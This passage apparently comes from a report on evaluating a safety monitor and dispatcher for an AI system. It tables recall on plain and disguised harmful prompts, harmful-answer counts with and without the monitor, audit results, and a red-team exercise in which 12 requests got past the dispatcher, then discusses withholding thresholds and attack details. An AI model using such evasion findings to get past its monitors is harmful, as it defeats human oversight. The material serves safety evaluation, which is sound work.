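| Recall on known harmful prompts | 700 of 1,000 plain prompts, 450 of 1,000 disguised ones |
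| Harmful answers with each route forced | 200 without the monitor, 30 with it |
| Harmful answers with the real and the ideal dispatcher | 90 and 30 |
| Random audit of the unescalated pool | 3,000 read by people, none harmful, recall at least 35% |
| Checks that failed to run | 40 of 55,000, all held until the monitor recovered |
| Attacks aimed at the dispatcher | 200 hours by testers who could see its scores, 12 requests got past |

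An operator may not want to publish the threshold or the details of successful attacks, because they could help an attacker. OpenAI already keeps a fuller internal report on its biological safeguards for this reason. An operator could share those rows confidentially with outside testers and publish the rest. The audit row is safe to publish because an attacker learns nothing useful from the size of a random sample. It is also the only row that measures what the dispatcher missed in real traffic.
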